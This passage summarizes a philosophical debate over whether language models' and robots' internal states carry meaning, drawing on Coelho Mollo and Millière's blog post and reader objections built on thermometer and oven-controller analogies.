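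Readers of the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière raised similar objections in the comments. Wolfgang Stegemann argued that people supply all the meaning when they write the training texts, set the targets and interpret the output. He wrote that a thermometer also correlates with temperature without understanding it. Wojciech Kryszak added that engineers also adjust simple controllers, such as the one that keeps an oven at a steady heat, until their internal states guide behaviour successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer the point about understanding, because they claim only that some states have content. Kryszak's objection is harder to answer, because the controller seems to meet both of their conditions.

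The comparison with a guidebook is weakest when nobody reads the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robots that learn from images, language and movement together, so training keeps some of their internal states because those states help the robot act successfully. When such a robot picks up the red cup and leaves the blue one, no reader has to connect "red" with the cup. A deflationist could reply that an oven controller also turns down the heat without anyone reading its output. Someone who accepts the two conditions could answer that the controller has a very simple kind of content, but the deflationist would take that as a reason to reject the conditions.
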